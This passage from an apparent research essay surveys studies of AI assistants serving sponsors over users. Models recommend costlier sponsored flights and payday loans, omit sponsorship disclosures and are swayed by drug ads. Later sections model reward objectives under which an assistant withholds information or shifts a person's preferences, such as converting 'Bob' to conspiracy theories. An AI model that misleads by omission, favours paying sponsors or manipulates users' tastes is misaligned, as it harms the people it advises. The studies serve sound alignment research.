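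In the April 2026 version of the paper, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. When the customer seemed to have little money, only 8 models recommended it more than half the time. Reasoning before answering raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for customers who seemed well off and lowered it by 9 points for those who seemed to have little money, though the decrease was not statistically significant. Larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the other four.

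Paying an extra $750 hurts a neurosurgeon less than a fast-food worker, so a model that weighs the customer's interest against the company's might well treat them differently, even though the neurosurgeon gets nothing for the extra money.

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline. GPT-5.1 with reasoning still brought up the sponsored flight in about 94% of trials. The models' answers contained no false statements about either flight, so a fact-check would have passed all of them. But answers that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship, though it also almost never praised the sponsored flight unfairly.

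In the third experiment, models were told to promote certain companies when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. When given a math problem, every model tried to solve it. Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised a study service in 47% of its answers, while GPT-5.1 never did. The other test involved payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested these lenders to people short of money in at least 60% of answers. With the same instructions, Claude did so in at most 1%.

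### How much weight the models put on the customer

Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the website's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. They then estimated how each model's choices depended on both:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(*a* + β × *D* + γ × *C*).

*D* is the change in the customer's utility if she takes the sponsored flight, calculated as the price difference divided by her wealth. This change is always negative. *C* is the website's commission on that flight. Both are expressed in standard deviations from their averages. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and *a* sets the rate in an average case. β is the weight on the customer and γ is the weight on the company, much like the outcome share and the commission in the earlier model.

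The table applies the published estimates for models that reasoned first. Its last two columns show the rate when the sponsored flight is one standard deviation worse for the customer and when the commission is one standard deviation higher.

| Model | β | γ | Average case | Worse for the customer | Higher commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.57 | 0.01 | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 33% | 18% | 41% |
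| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.07 | 77% | 58% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.28 | 0.20 | 66% | 59% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.14 | 0.18 | 90% | 89% | 92% |

With reasoning, 20 of the 22 models in the regression put more weight on the customer (β) than on the commission (γ). GPT-4o puts far more weight on the customer, but it still recommends the more expensive flight in most cases. Claude 3 Haiku hardly responds to either. These models behave more as if they were following an instruction without considering whom it harms than as if they were trying to earn a commission.

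The estimates are a limited measure of loyalty. Claude 4.5 Opus's estimates are all zero because it never recommended the sponsored flight in this test, so its weights can't be inferred from its choices. Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always recommended the flight, which makes its weights hard to infer too. For all but two of the models that reasoned, the measure of fit was below 0.14 (1 is perfect), so wealth and commission explain only a small part of their choices.

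A large β can also reflect concern for making the sale. When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rate was low because such a recommendation was unlikely to lead to a sale. When customers could afford neither flight, the rate was 31.5%, although buying the more expensive one would have left them further in debt.

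### The same test on newer models

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. So newer models do not reliably avoid the problem, though most of the ten are small.

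Such figures depend heavily on details of the method. Maier and colleagues first measured a rate of only 4.7%, because the model judging the answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

Their results also match the original less closely than they suggest. They found a rate of 61% for GPT-3.5 and compared it with 70%, which they got by applying σ to the original baseline of about 0.85. But the published fits make sense only if the baselines are already probabilities. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, has a baseline of 1.00 and an almost perfect fit. The original rate is therefore about 85%, and the gap is about 24 percentage points, some of which may come from differences between the two set-ups.

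### Ads that work without an instruction

The models in the flight tests had instructions to favour the sponsors. *Ad-verse Effects*, a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, left out such instructions. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues published it in The Lancet Digital Health on November 11, 2026, and *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the results.

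The researchers gave 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. They presented each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug ad, and changed nothing else. Across 258,559 responses, models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% of the time with it. This net increase equals about a fifth of the share that chose another treatment without the ad. In four cases, the share choosing the drug rose from 0% to 100%.

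The models stood to gain nothing from the choice, so the ad must have changed which treatment they judged best. An assistant whose only objective was the patient's welfare could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the assistant would have to treat the ad as a one-sided selection of evidence and discount it. In a sample of free-text answers, the models mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time, although they repeated its claims more often. This failure resembles that of the doctors who forgot who had sponsored their teaching session.

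Most of the shifts were between appropriate treatments, and ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. That limits the medical harm but makes the influence hard to notice in any single answer. The researchers did not study costs, which could matter a lot if the advertised drug is an expensive brand and the alternative is a cheap generic.

### Remedies

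The Mount Sinai result supports keeping ads out of the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. Placing ads below the answer does this only if the model writing the answer never sees them. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies outside services that insert ads into the results a model receives when it uses a tool. A developer's rule about its own ads does not cover these. Omar and colleagues recommend testing models with and without promotional material, which would detect the influence of ads whatever their source.

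Labels help less once an ad is part of the answer. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that works personalized ads into its replies, and tested it with 179 people. The ads lowered its scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. Qiu and Mei conclude from this and related work that users often miss such ads and can find the answers at least as helpful as ad-free ones. If so, ratings given at the end of a conversation would do little to discourage these ads. Hindsight feedback might discourage them if buyers had since learned what the alternatives cost.

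Instructions that put the customer first have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues added a line telling models to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A company therefore has to test such an instruction on the model it uses. It also has to be willing to add the instruction even though the sponsor pays it.

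Customers can protect themselves more easily by adding a short request. Maier and colleagues tested four, and the most effective used about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) to ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten newer models, and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI. A recommendation leaves out the prices that a table has to show, so the request moves the model towards full disclosure. But the request helps only people who think to make it, and a table can still leave out the best option.

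A table of lenders would not help someone who should not take out a payday loan. In their version of that test, Maier and colleagues found that the ten newer models promoted such loans in 95.8% of answers and the two OpenAI models in all 200. They counted an answer as promotion if it contained certain keywords, even if it warned against the loans. They estimate that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but they checked only 30 answers, and finding no errors in 30 would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. The true figure is still likely to be high, and a customer who should not borrow depends on the model to disregard the sponsor, as Claude 4.5 Opus did.

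## People who are still finding out what they like

Every objective considered so far assumes that the person knows her own tastes and lacks only facts about the world, but often she doesn't know her tastes either. Someone who has never climbed can learn everything about a climbing gym's prices and routes and still not know whether she would enjoy climbing. In the milder form of this problem, her taste is settled but she has not yet discovered it.

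### Tastes as part of the state

The earlier results still hold if the state includes the person's tastes. The state is then the pair (*s*, θ), where *s* is the facts about her options and θ is her tastes, and her utility *u*(*a*, *s*, θ) is a fixed function of the action and the state, as before. If an assistant is rewarded in proportion to her eventual utility, its payoff is still convex in her posterior, so it loses nothing by telling her everything.

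An assistant can know things about θ that the person doesn't, because it may know how similar people felt after trying the same option. Suppose a year's membership at a climbing gym is worth +1 to her if she enjoys climbing and -1 if she doesn't. The assistant can tell which of two equally likely groups she resembles. In the first group, 70% of those who joined enjoyed it, and in the second, 20% did. Without advice, she puts her chance of enjoying it at 0.45 and doesn't join. If the assistant tells her which group she resembles, she joins only if it is the first, and gains 0.2 on average.

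The assistant can help her further by passing on more detail. Suppose sociable and solitary people are equally common in the first group, and 95% of the sociable ones enjoyed climbing but only 45% of the solitary ones. The assistant has these figures but doesn't know which kind of person she is. She does, but she could not have guessed which kind liked climbing more. If the assistant tells her only that 70% of the group enjoyed it, she joins whichever kind she is. If it tells her both figures, she joins only if she is sociable, and her average gain rises to 0.225, as long as neither kind in the second group has an even chance or better of enjoying it.

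### Whether there is a settled taste to find

This treatment assumes that θ exists before she asks for advice. Charles Plott defended that assumption for economics in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), calling it the *discovered preference hypothesis*. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that, under this hypothesis, each person has coherent preferences, but biases can sway her choices in unfamiliar tasks. It also holds that with enough practice and a good enough incentive, her choices come to reflect what she really prefers.

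The evidence is mixed on whether experience brings people's choices closer to standards of rationality. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, cite several experiments in which it did. But in tests by Sugden and three colleagues, people often kept violating expected utility theory despite repeated practice and real incentives.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman accepted part of the idea in emails that Sugden published. He thought people often sense which of their choices better expresses their "true self". For example, people are less willing to buy a theatre ticket after losing the original than after losing the same amount in cash. Kahneman had observed informally that people who answered the lost-ticket question first often switched to buying after they heard the lost-cash question, while those who heard the lost-cash question first still chose to buy after hearing the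 other.

However, some people chose differently depending on whether a health policy was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost, and neither answer felt truer to them. In such cases, the assistant may have no θ to report or serve. Sugden doubts the idea of a true self altogether.

An assistant could at least check whether a person has a preference before relying on it. In a study for *Beyond expert users* (2026), people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each feature, such as the neckline, they could answer directly or say they needed more information. Those who did saw further material and could then state a preference or say that they did not care. The researchers took any written answer as a sign that someone had formed a preference. This is a generous test, because people can name a neckline without having learned much about what they like.

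### Learning by trying

Reports from similar people narrow down her tastes but seldom settle them, so at some point she has to try the option. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models a person who learns what an option is worth to her by consuming it. When she chooses *c* today and will choose from a menu *A* tomorrow, the value of her plan is

expected *u*(*c*) + δ × expected value of the best choice from *A*, given what *c* has taught her,

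where δ is the weight she puts on tomorrow.

In Cooke's example, Alice commutes by bus and has never used Uber, which has just come to her city. Suppose a bus ride is worth 0.5 to her, and an Uber ride is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. If she has only one journey left, she takes the bus. If she will face the same choice tomorrow, taking the bus today is worth 0.5 + 0.5δ. Taking Uber today is worth 0.4 + 0.7δ, because she will use it again if she likes it and go back to the bus if she doesn't. She therefore tries Uber if δ is above one half.

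In Cooke's example, Alice takes the bus to work on what she thinks is her last day of commuting. She then learns that she will keep the job for a few more weeks, and takes an Uber home. Her tastes have not changed, but an assistant that inferred them from her rides would conclude that they had.

In *Preference Discovery* (2019), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig tested how thoroughly people explore. They assigned 646 online participants fixed values of 50 to 80 points for ten fictional fruits, but showed them only a rough guess of each value. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Participants could always buy bread instead, which they knew was worth 65 points, and they earned money according to the value of what they bought.

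| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every fruit | 16% | 50% |
| Tried every fruit better than bread | 26% | 58% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 85% | 90% |

By the twentieth round, participants undervalued the fruits they had not tried by about 15 points on average. People discover that they have overestimated a fruit when they buy it, but they don't buy the fruits they underestimate. People with 20 rounds had more to gain from early trials, yet they tried fewer fruits in the first round than people with 10 rounds. The experiment cannot show whether people have settled tastes in ordinary life, because the researchers supplied the tastes.

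*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025) shows theoretically that people may never learn some of their own tastes, because trying something new means giving up something else. Learning is less likely for people who are impatient, risk-averse or poor. An assistant that passes on reports from others could help these people most, since they give up less by reading a report than by trying something they turn out not to like.

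### Helping someone who is still learning

In the assistance games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person knows her own preference. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a harder case in which neither she nor the assistant knows it at first. A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice between options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the assistant picks that option or a different one. She then experiences the payoff, but the assistant sees only what she asks for.

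If a person already knew her tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong thing, the assistant could give her whatever she had asked for most often. Its expected total loss from mistakes would stay finite, however long they continued. But if she is still learning, the same rule can leave her with the worse option forever. Suppose she knows what one restaurant is worth, and her first meal at a better restaurant happens to be worse than that. If she always asks for the restaurant with the better average so far, she keeps asking for the first, and the assistant never sends her back to the second.

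Chan and colleagues prove that a different rule works if she asks most often for whatever has the best average so far. The assistant has her try every option repeatedly, at increasingly long intervals, and otherwise gives her the option she has asked for most. Her averages become accurate, and the share of rounds spent on worse options falls to zero.

A person who learns poorly on her own can still be easy to help. If she repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure, she never settles on the best one. But each request reveals whether she liked the last round, so in theory an assistant can do as well as if it observed the payoffs directly.

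The researchers tested this on simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds, each ending in success or failure. The table shows the average change in successes when a trained assistant stepped in.

| How the person chooses | Assistant has the right model of her learning | Assistant assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | -3.95 |
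| Repeats after success, switches after failure | +3.75 | -1.97 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | -0.19 |
| Favours promising or little-tried options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | -0.71 | -1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the person already knew her tastes left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than if they had no help. Even an assistant that allowed for learning often did harm if it assumed the wrong kind. None of these learners was a real person, and Chan and colleagues note that how people actually learn matters a great deal here.

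In the model, the assistant and the person also cannot talk to each other. If the assistant could ask her whether she liked something, it would not have to guess from her next request, but it would have to rely on her answer. The assistant in the model can also override her, while an adviser has to persuade her to try something.

### Withholding so that other people can learn

An assistant that serves many people may have reason to encourage some of them to try new things, even though each person who does so risks a bad result and the benefit goes mostly to those who come later. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2023) surveys research on this problem, which is called *incentivized exploration*.

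Suppose two people with the same tastes ask for advice one after the other. A familiar option is worth 0.5 to each, and a new one is worth either 1 to both or 0 to both. The assistant has an early report on the new option, which is equally likely to put the chance that it is worth 1 at 0.4 or at 0.7. If the first person tries the new option, the assistant learns the result and tells the second.

| Policy | First person's utility | Second person's utility | Total |
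|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the first person what the report says | 0.600 | 0.675 | 1.275 |
| Keep the report from her | 0.550 | 0.775 | 1.325 |

When the report is good, the first person tries the new option under either policy. When it is bad and she hears about it, she chooses the familiar option, and so does the second person. If the assistant keeps quiet, she puts the chance at 0.55 and tries the new option, even if she knows the policy. When the report is bad, keeping quiet lowers her utility by 0.1 and raises the second person's by 0.2. An assistant that aims only to maximize their total utility therefore withholds the bad report.

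Suppose one person makes both choices and cares about them equally. When she hears the bad report, her calculation is the same as Alice's with δ at 1. Trying the new option first is worth 1.1 in total and avoiding it is worth 1, so she tries it even if the assistant tells her everything. Withholding could also hurt her. If the report could put the chance at 0.2, trying would be worth only 0.8, and she would need to know that. The assistant again has a motive to withhold if she ignores tomorrow and it does not, and the participants in the fruit experiment were only partly far-sighted.

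*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) analyses a long line of people who each choose once. In one example, the first option is equally likely to be worth anything from -1 to 5, and the second anything from -5 to 5. The first person takes the first option. If a website publishes her result, the second person tries the second option only when that result is below 0, which happens one time in six.

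The website can do better by giving only a recommendation. It recommends the second option whenever the first person's result was below 1. The second person knows that such results average 0, which is also the average value of the second option, so she is willing to follow the recommendation. She now tries the second option one time in three. The website can ask later people to take larger risks, because a recommendation may also mean that someone before them has found the second option to be better. Kremer and colleagues prove that only a limited number of people have to explore, however long the line is.

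The navigation app Waze is a real example. Its president admitted that it sometimes sends drivers down a road because it has no information about that road.

Credibility limits such a policy. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, give the example of a film that is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Suppose watching it takes time that a viewer values at 0.5, the film has a 40% chance of being good, and the website's research identifies one in eight of the good films before anyone watches. If the website has good news about a film, it recommends the film to everyone. If it has none, it can still recommend the film to up to 20% of viewers. At that rate, a recommended film has an even chance of being good. At any higher rate, viewers would stop following the advice.

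The early viewers who follow these recommendations gain nothing on average, just like the customers of the commission-maximizing assistant in the first section, but here other viewers get the benefit. People might agree to this beforehand. In the two-person example, someone equally likely to come first or second expects about 0.66 if the assistant withholds the report and 0.64 if it doesn't. Kremer and colleagues note that if a planner serves the average person, its interests don't conflict with those of people who have no idea of their place in line. But someone who knows she is first would rather see the report.

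A more open alternative is to pay the first person. If the report is bad, slightly more than 0.1 would persuade her to try the new option knowingly, and the second person would gain 0.2. Che and Hörner suggest that their results may apply to clinical trials, where patients accept that doctors will not tell them which treatment they are getting. But those patients have agreed to take part, unlike someone who asks an assistant for a film.

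### Rewards settled by her own reports

Only she can say whether she enjoyed something, so any reward for advice about her tastes depends on her report. A proper scoring rule then rewards the best forecast of what she will say, which may differ from how she will feel. Suppose she has a 0.8 chance of having a lasting taste for climbing, but after one session people judge their lasting taste correctly only 70% of the time. The assistant maximizes its expected score by forecasting

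0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

If she reads this as her chance of enjoying climbing, she will be too pessimistic. If the developer waits three months, by which point people judge correctly 95% of the time, the best forecast is 0.77.

The main danger with an outcome share, as with the simulator errors discussed earlier, is errors that are more common in one direction. Suppose half the people who did not enjoy an expensive retreat say that they did, because they don't like to admit wasting the money. A retreat that 50% of people enjoy then gets good reports from 75%, and ranks above a local course that 70% enjoy and everyone reports on accurately.

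People can also misjudge an experience they have just had. Kahneman and colleagues published an experiment in 1993 in which participants held a hand in painfully cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds. Another began the same way but continued for 30 more seconds, while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When participants had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one. An assistant rewarded according to how they remembered the trials would recommend the longer one, even though it added 30 seconds of discomfort.

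Early reports are usually the least reliable, because a single try is a small sample. If enjoyment varies from one occasion to the next, the average of nine tries has a third of the random error of one. People who dislike their first try seldom try eight more times, so unlucky first impressions tend to go uncorrected. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an assistant that watched five choices and assumed the person knew her own tastes often became overconfident. For three of the five kinds of learner, its estimate of her tastes was worse than if it had seen no choices.

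*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) found that recommender systems can amplify such errors if they ignore that users are still learning. The paper's remedy is to show users varied items at first, so that their later feedback is better informed. Users get fewer good recommendations early on, so a developer who rewards the assistant by each day's ratings would train it not to offer this variety.

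### Experiences that she cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this approach fails for some choices. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Nobody can convey the taste of durian, a pungent tropical fruit, to someone who has never eaten it. Paul's main example is having a first child. People ordinarily choose by imagining each outcome, judging how much they would value living through it, and picking the best. Someone who can't know what an outcome is like can't assign it a value, so she can't calculate its expected utility. More description from an assistant would not teach her what the outcome is like.

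Several philosophers replied that she can learn how good an experience is likely to be without knowing what it is like. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that she can rely on the testimony of people who have had it. Richard Pettigrew proposed treating her utility as one of the things she is uncertain about, which is what including θ in the state does. The person considering the climbing gym only had to know how many people like her had enjoyed it, so she didn't need to imagine climbing.

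Some evidence suggests that other people's reports of an experience predict how much a person will enjoy it better than imagination does. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2009 that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the man than from his profile and photograph. The women tended to expect the profile and photograph to be the better guide. An assistant that has many such ratings could help a person who would not think to ask for them.

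Paul objects that someone who decides by other people's reports sets aside her own view of what her life would be like, which is a serious loss in a choice as personal as parenthood. This objection is about how she should decide, and it gives an assistant that shares her utility no reason to hide the reports, since she can ignore them if she prefers.

The reply is weaker for experiences that are also *personally transformative*, meaning that they change what someone cares about. A mother who says she is glad she had a child may be judging by tastes she acquired from having one. Her testimony is good evidence of how the person asking would feel afterwards, but it does not settle whether that person's later tastes should count for more than their current ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) raises the same question about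 AI systems that can influence what people want.

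## People whose preferences are changed by the advice

Advice can help a person discover a taste she already has, such as a taste for climbing when she has never climbed, but it can also give her new tastes. A shopper who asks which watch to buy may come to care about watches, and a patient who reads other patients' stories may start to mind a scar that never used to bother her. If the assistant's reward depends on the person's utility, its advice can then change how that reward is measured.

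### Earlier and later tastes

Let θ(*m*) be the tastes she has after hearing message *m*, and *p* her posterior. For an assistant rewarded by her later utility, the message is worth

max over *a* of Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*, θ(*m*)).

With fixed tastes, her best expected payoff was a convex function of her belief *p* alone, so splitting a message into more precise ones never lowered it. When messages can change her tastes, each one can produce a different curve, and a vague message may produce a higher one. Blackwell's argument also fails, because she can ignore a fact that doesn't help her but can't choose to keep the tastes she had before she heard it.

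The previous section kept the earlier results by making θ part of the state, which worked because no message could change θ. Carroll and colleagues explain why this does not help when advice can change the person's tastes. A single function of actions, facts and current tastes may value each outcome as she rates it at the time, which rewards the assistant for changing her ratings. If the function does not do this, it leaves open which tastes should count.

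Two cases show why it is hard to choose between judging advice by a person's old tastes and judging it by her new ones. In the first, full disclosure doesn't change her tastes, and she picks product A, which is worth 1 to her. A slanted message about product B's prestige would lead her to pick B, which is worth 0.8 by her old tastes and 1.5 by her new ones. In the second, she values a course of study at 0.2 and the alternative at 0.5. An honest sample lesson would lead her to value the course at 0.9 and take it.

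| What the assistant does | Value by her initial tastes | Value by her later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses everything, she picks A | 1 | 1 |
| Slants its message, she picks B | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Withholds the lesson, she takes the alternative | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Offers the lesson, she takes the course | 0.2 | 0.9 |

When advice can change a person's preferences, an assistant rewarded by her utility under the new preferences slants its message, and one rewarded by her utility under the original preferences withholds the lesson that would change them. Most people would probably want an assistant that does neither.

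If the assistant's objective is a compromise between the two rewards, any weight on her later tastes that makes it offer the lesson also makes it slant its message. With a weight of *w* on her later tastes and the rest on her initial tastes, slanting the message gives the higher reward when 0.8 + 0.7*w* exceeds 1, or when *w* is above 2/7. Offering the lesson gives the higher reward when 0.2 + 0.7*w* exceeds 0.5, or when *w* is above 3/7.

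These comparisons assume that a unit of utility means the same before and after the change. We can't confirm this from her choices, because halving all her later utilities wouldn't change any of them. With those utilities halved, the slanted message would be worth only 0.75, and full disclosure would be better. An aligned assistant could safely get extra reward in a bad flu season, because no message can change the season. But if the extra reward depends on her mood or her standards, the assistant gains by making her easier to please, regardless of what she buys.

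If the sample lesson only informs her about a taste she already had, and she is a Bayesian, her possible valuations after the lesson must average out to her current 0.2. If she is instead sure that she will value the course at 0.9 afterwards, she is predicting a change in her tastes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction. A person's preferences after learning or reasoning are better informed than her earlier ones, so an assistant can reasonably aim at them. Preferences that have drifted, or that she has decided to change, are not better informed in this way.

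Economists faced the same problem in studying advertising that changes tastes. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found that markets produce too much of this advertising, even judged by people's later tastes and counting the sellers' monopoly profits. If there is too much even by the standard most favourable to advertising, nobody has to choose between earlier and later tastes as the standard. But Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the analysis fails with more than one consumer. Suppose there is one unit of a product, which Ann values at 5 and Beth at 4, and an advertisement raises Beth's value to 9. The product moves from Ann to Beth, a gain of 4 by later tastes that Dixit and Norman's analysis leaves out.

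### Advice that changes how she feels

Full disclosure can also lose in a milder case, where her tastes stay the same but she cares about her own beliefs. Lipnowski and Mathevet study a benevolent adviser to such a person. In one of their examples, she dislikes having to change her mind. Suppose she has to guess whether something is true and starts at even odds. She loses the square of her error, plus λ times the distance her belief moves. A message that moves her belief by *d* in either direction changes her expected utility by

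*d*² - λ*d*.

This is positive only if *d* is larger than λ, and above λ it grows with *d*. The largest possible move is one half, so the adviser should tell her everything if λ is below one half and nothing if it is above.

How much an adviser should tell someone with weak self-control depends on whether the information tempts her. If she is deciding whether to save or spend, the adviser should tell her everything about the return on her savings, because that information appeals only to her patient side. News about the weather at a holiday resort tempts her to spend, so it may be best to disclose only some of it. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) conclude that a tempted person "should not know what he is missing".

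They also describe a patient who likes good news but would rather not learn that she has an incurable illness. Her doctor should recommend no treatment only when she is healthy, so that this advice always reassures her. To spare her from knowing the worst, he should sometimes recommend drastic treatment even when she is healthy. In all these examples, the person's welfare is a fixed function of her actions and beliefs, so nobody has to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

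*Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to modelling a real change of tastes. The receiver revises her attitude to risk when she learns the state, and the sender takes this into account when designing the information it provides. In Liu's application, a reinsurer informs an insurance company that buys cover from it. The reinsurer gains from being able to influence the insurer's attitude to risk in some settings but not in others. The receiver's later attitude has to be consistent with her earlier one, so it can't change arbitrarily.

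### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues built a model without that restriction, which they call a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. At each step of the interaction, the world is in some state and the person is in some cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. The assistant acts, and both states may change. Each θ has its own reward function, which can rate any action, even one taken while she is in a different cognitive state. The developer has to combine these ratings into one objective for the whole interaction.

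In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing for a step, he returns to normal.

| Who is rating | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | -100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | -100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts out ordinary, and the system maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step. Over *H* steps, doing nothing gets a total of 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout gets -100 in the first step and 100 in each later one, for a total of 100*H* - 200. The second total is larger when *H* is at least 3, so in that case the system converts him.

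Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others. The third column of the table applies when Bob starts out ordinary and the interaction lasts at least three steps.

| Objective | Tastes that count | What happens to Bob | Influence it rewards or forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Converted | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end, applied to every step | Converted | Rewards any change that makes him approve of what happened |
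| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Left alone | Rewards preventing later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Left alone | Gives no credit for improving his tastes, but can still reward changing them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, if they develop as they would have without the system | Left alone | Forbids all influence on tastes, good or bad |
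| Myopic reward | His current ones, for the next step only | Left alone | Rewards influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Rewards whatever serves the chosen tastes |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Left alone | Allows only influence that is no worse than inaction by any of them |

The "UD" in the last name stands for "unambiguously desirable". If several policies pass that test, the objective requires one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to some of his possible tastes without being worse according to others.

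Six of the eight objectives can leave Bob alone, but that does not make them safe. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one under both initial and myopic reward. Under initial reward, it would even convert him back if he recovered by chance.

Some objectives that protect Bob fail someone like Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate each step of it at -10. Initial reward, natural-shifts reward and myopic reward all push him into poetry and keep him there. Real-time reward does not push him into poetry, although it does convert Bob.

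Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD handle both men acceptably, in each case by doing nothing. That is too cautious for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at -100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at -100. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, so an objective that depends only on ratings has to treat them alike, even though many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone.

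The objectives do no better at separating the slanted message from the sample lesson. If she would have kept her initial tastes without the assistant, real-time and final reward allow both kinds of influence, while initial reward, natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD rule out both. Myopic reward rules out both if her choice falls in the same step as the message, and doesn't count the choice if it comes later. Only privileged reward can rule out the slant and allow the lesson, and then only if the developer has already made the judgement the objective was supposed to supply, by deciding to assess the product by her old tastes and the course by her new ones.

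A defender of real-time reward could point out that Bob ends up happy, but ordinary Bob could not reliably protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he rated the first step at -1,000 instead of -100, the system would still convert him whenever the interaction lasted at least 13 steps. He could lower his rating further for longer interactions, but Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in return, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

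Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either rewards unwanted influence in some situation or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, so they prove that these failures can happen but don't show how common they are. The researchers also assume that the developer knows every set of preferences a person could have and how she moves between them. Real developers would have to estimate this, which makes the problem harder. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

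*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their analysis and treats it as a failure of alignment when an assistant is rewarded for going against a user's true preferences. That seems right for lies and flattery, but in Bob's and Diana's cases it is unclear which preferences are the true ones.

### How far ahead the assistant looks

Researchers had disagreed about whether a system influences people less if it plans over a shorter period. Carroll and colleagues find that the answer depends on the kind of influence. Some kinds take many steps, so a system that plans only a few steps ahead never learns them. Others lower the system's reward at first and raise it only later.

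A general theorem about real-time reward covers the case where a person's tastes can change only once, and permanently. If her ratings after the change can be higher on average than they could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, because it loses reward only once and gains at every step afterward.

Planning less far ahead can also cause a system to overlook the later harms of influence. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader trust the site less later, and a system that plans one step ahead counts only the click. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid such clickbait.

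Influencing a person is sometimes worthwhile for a system only over periods of medium length. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy only if the system counts between 6 and 15 steps. A developer who lengthens the period to discourage clickbait may therefore make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction.

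### A model that learned to leave out the harm

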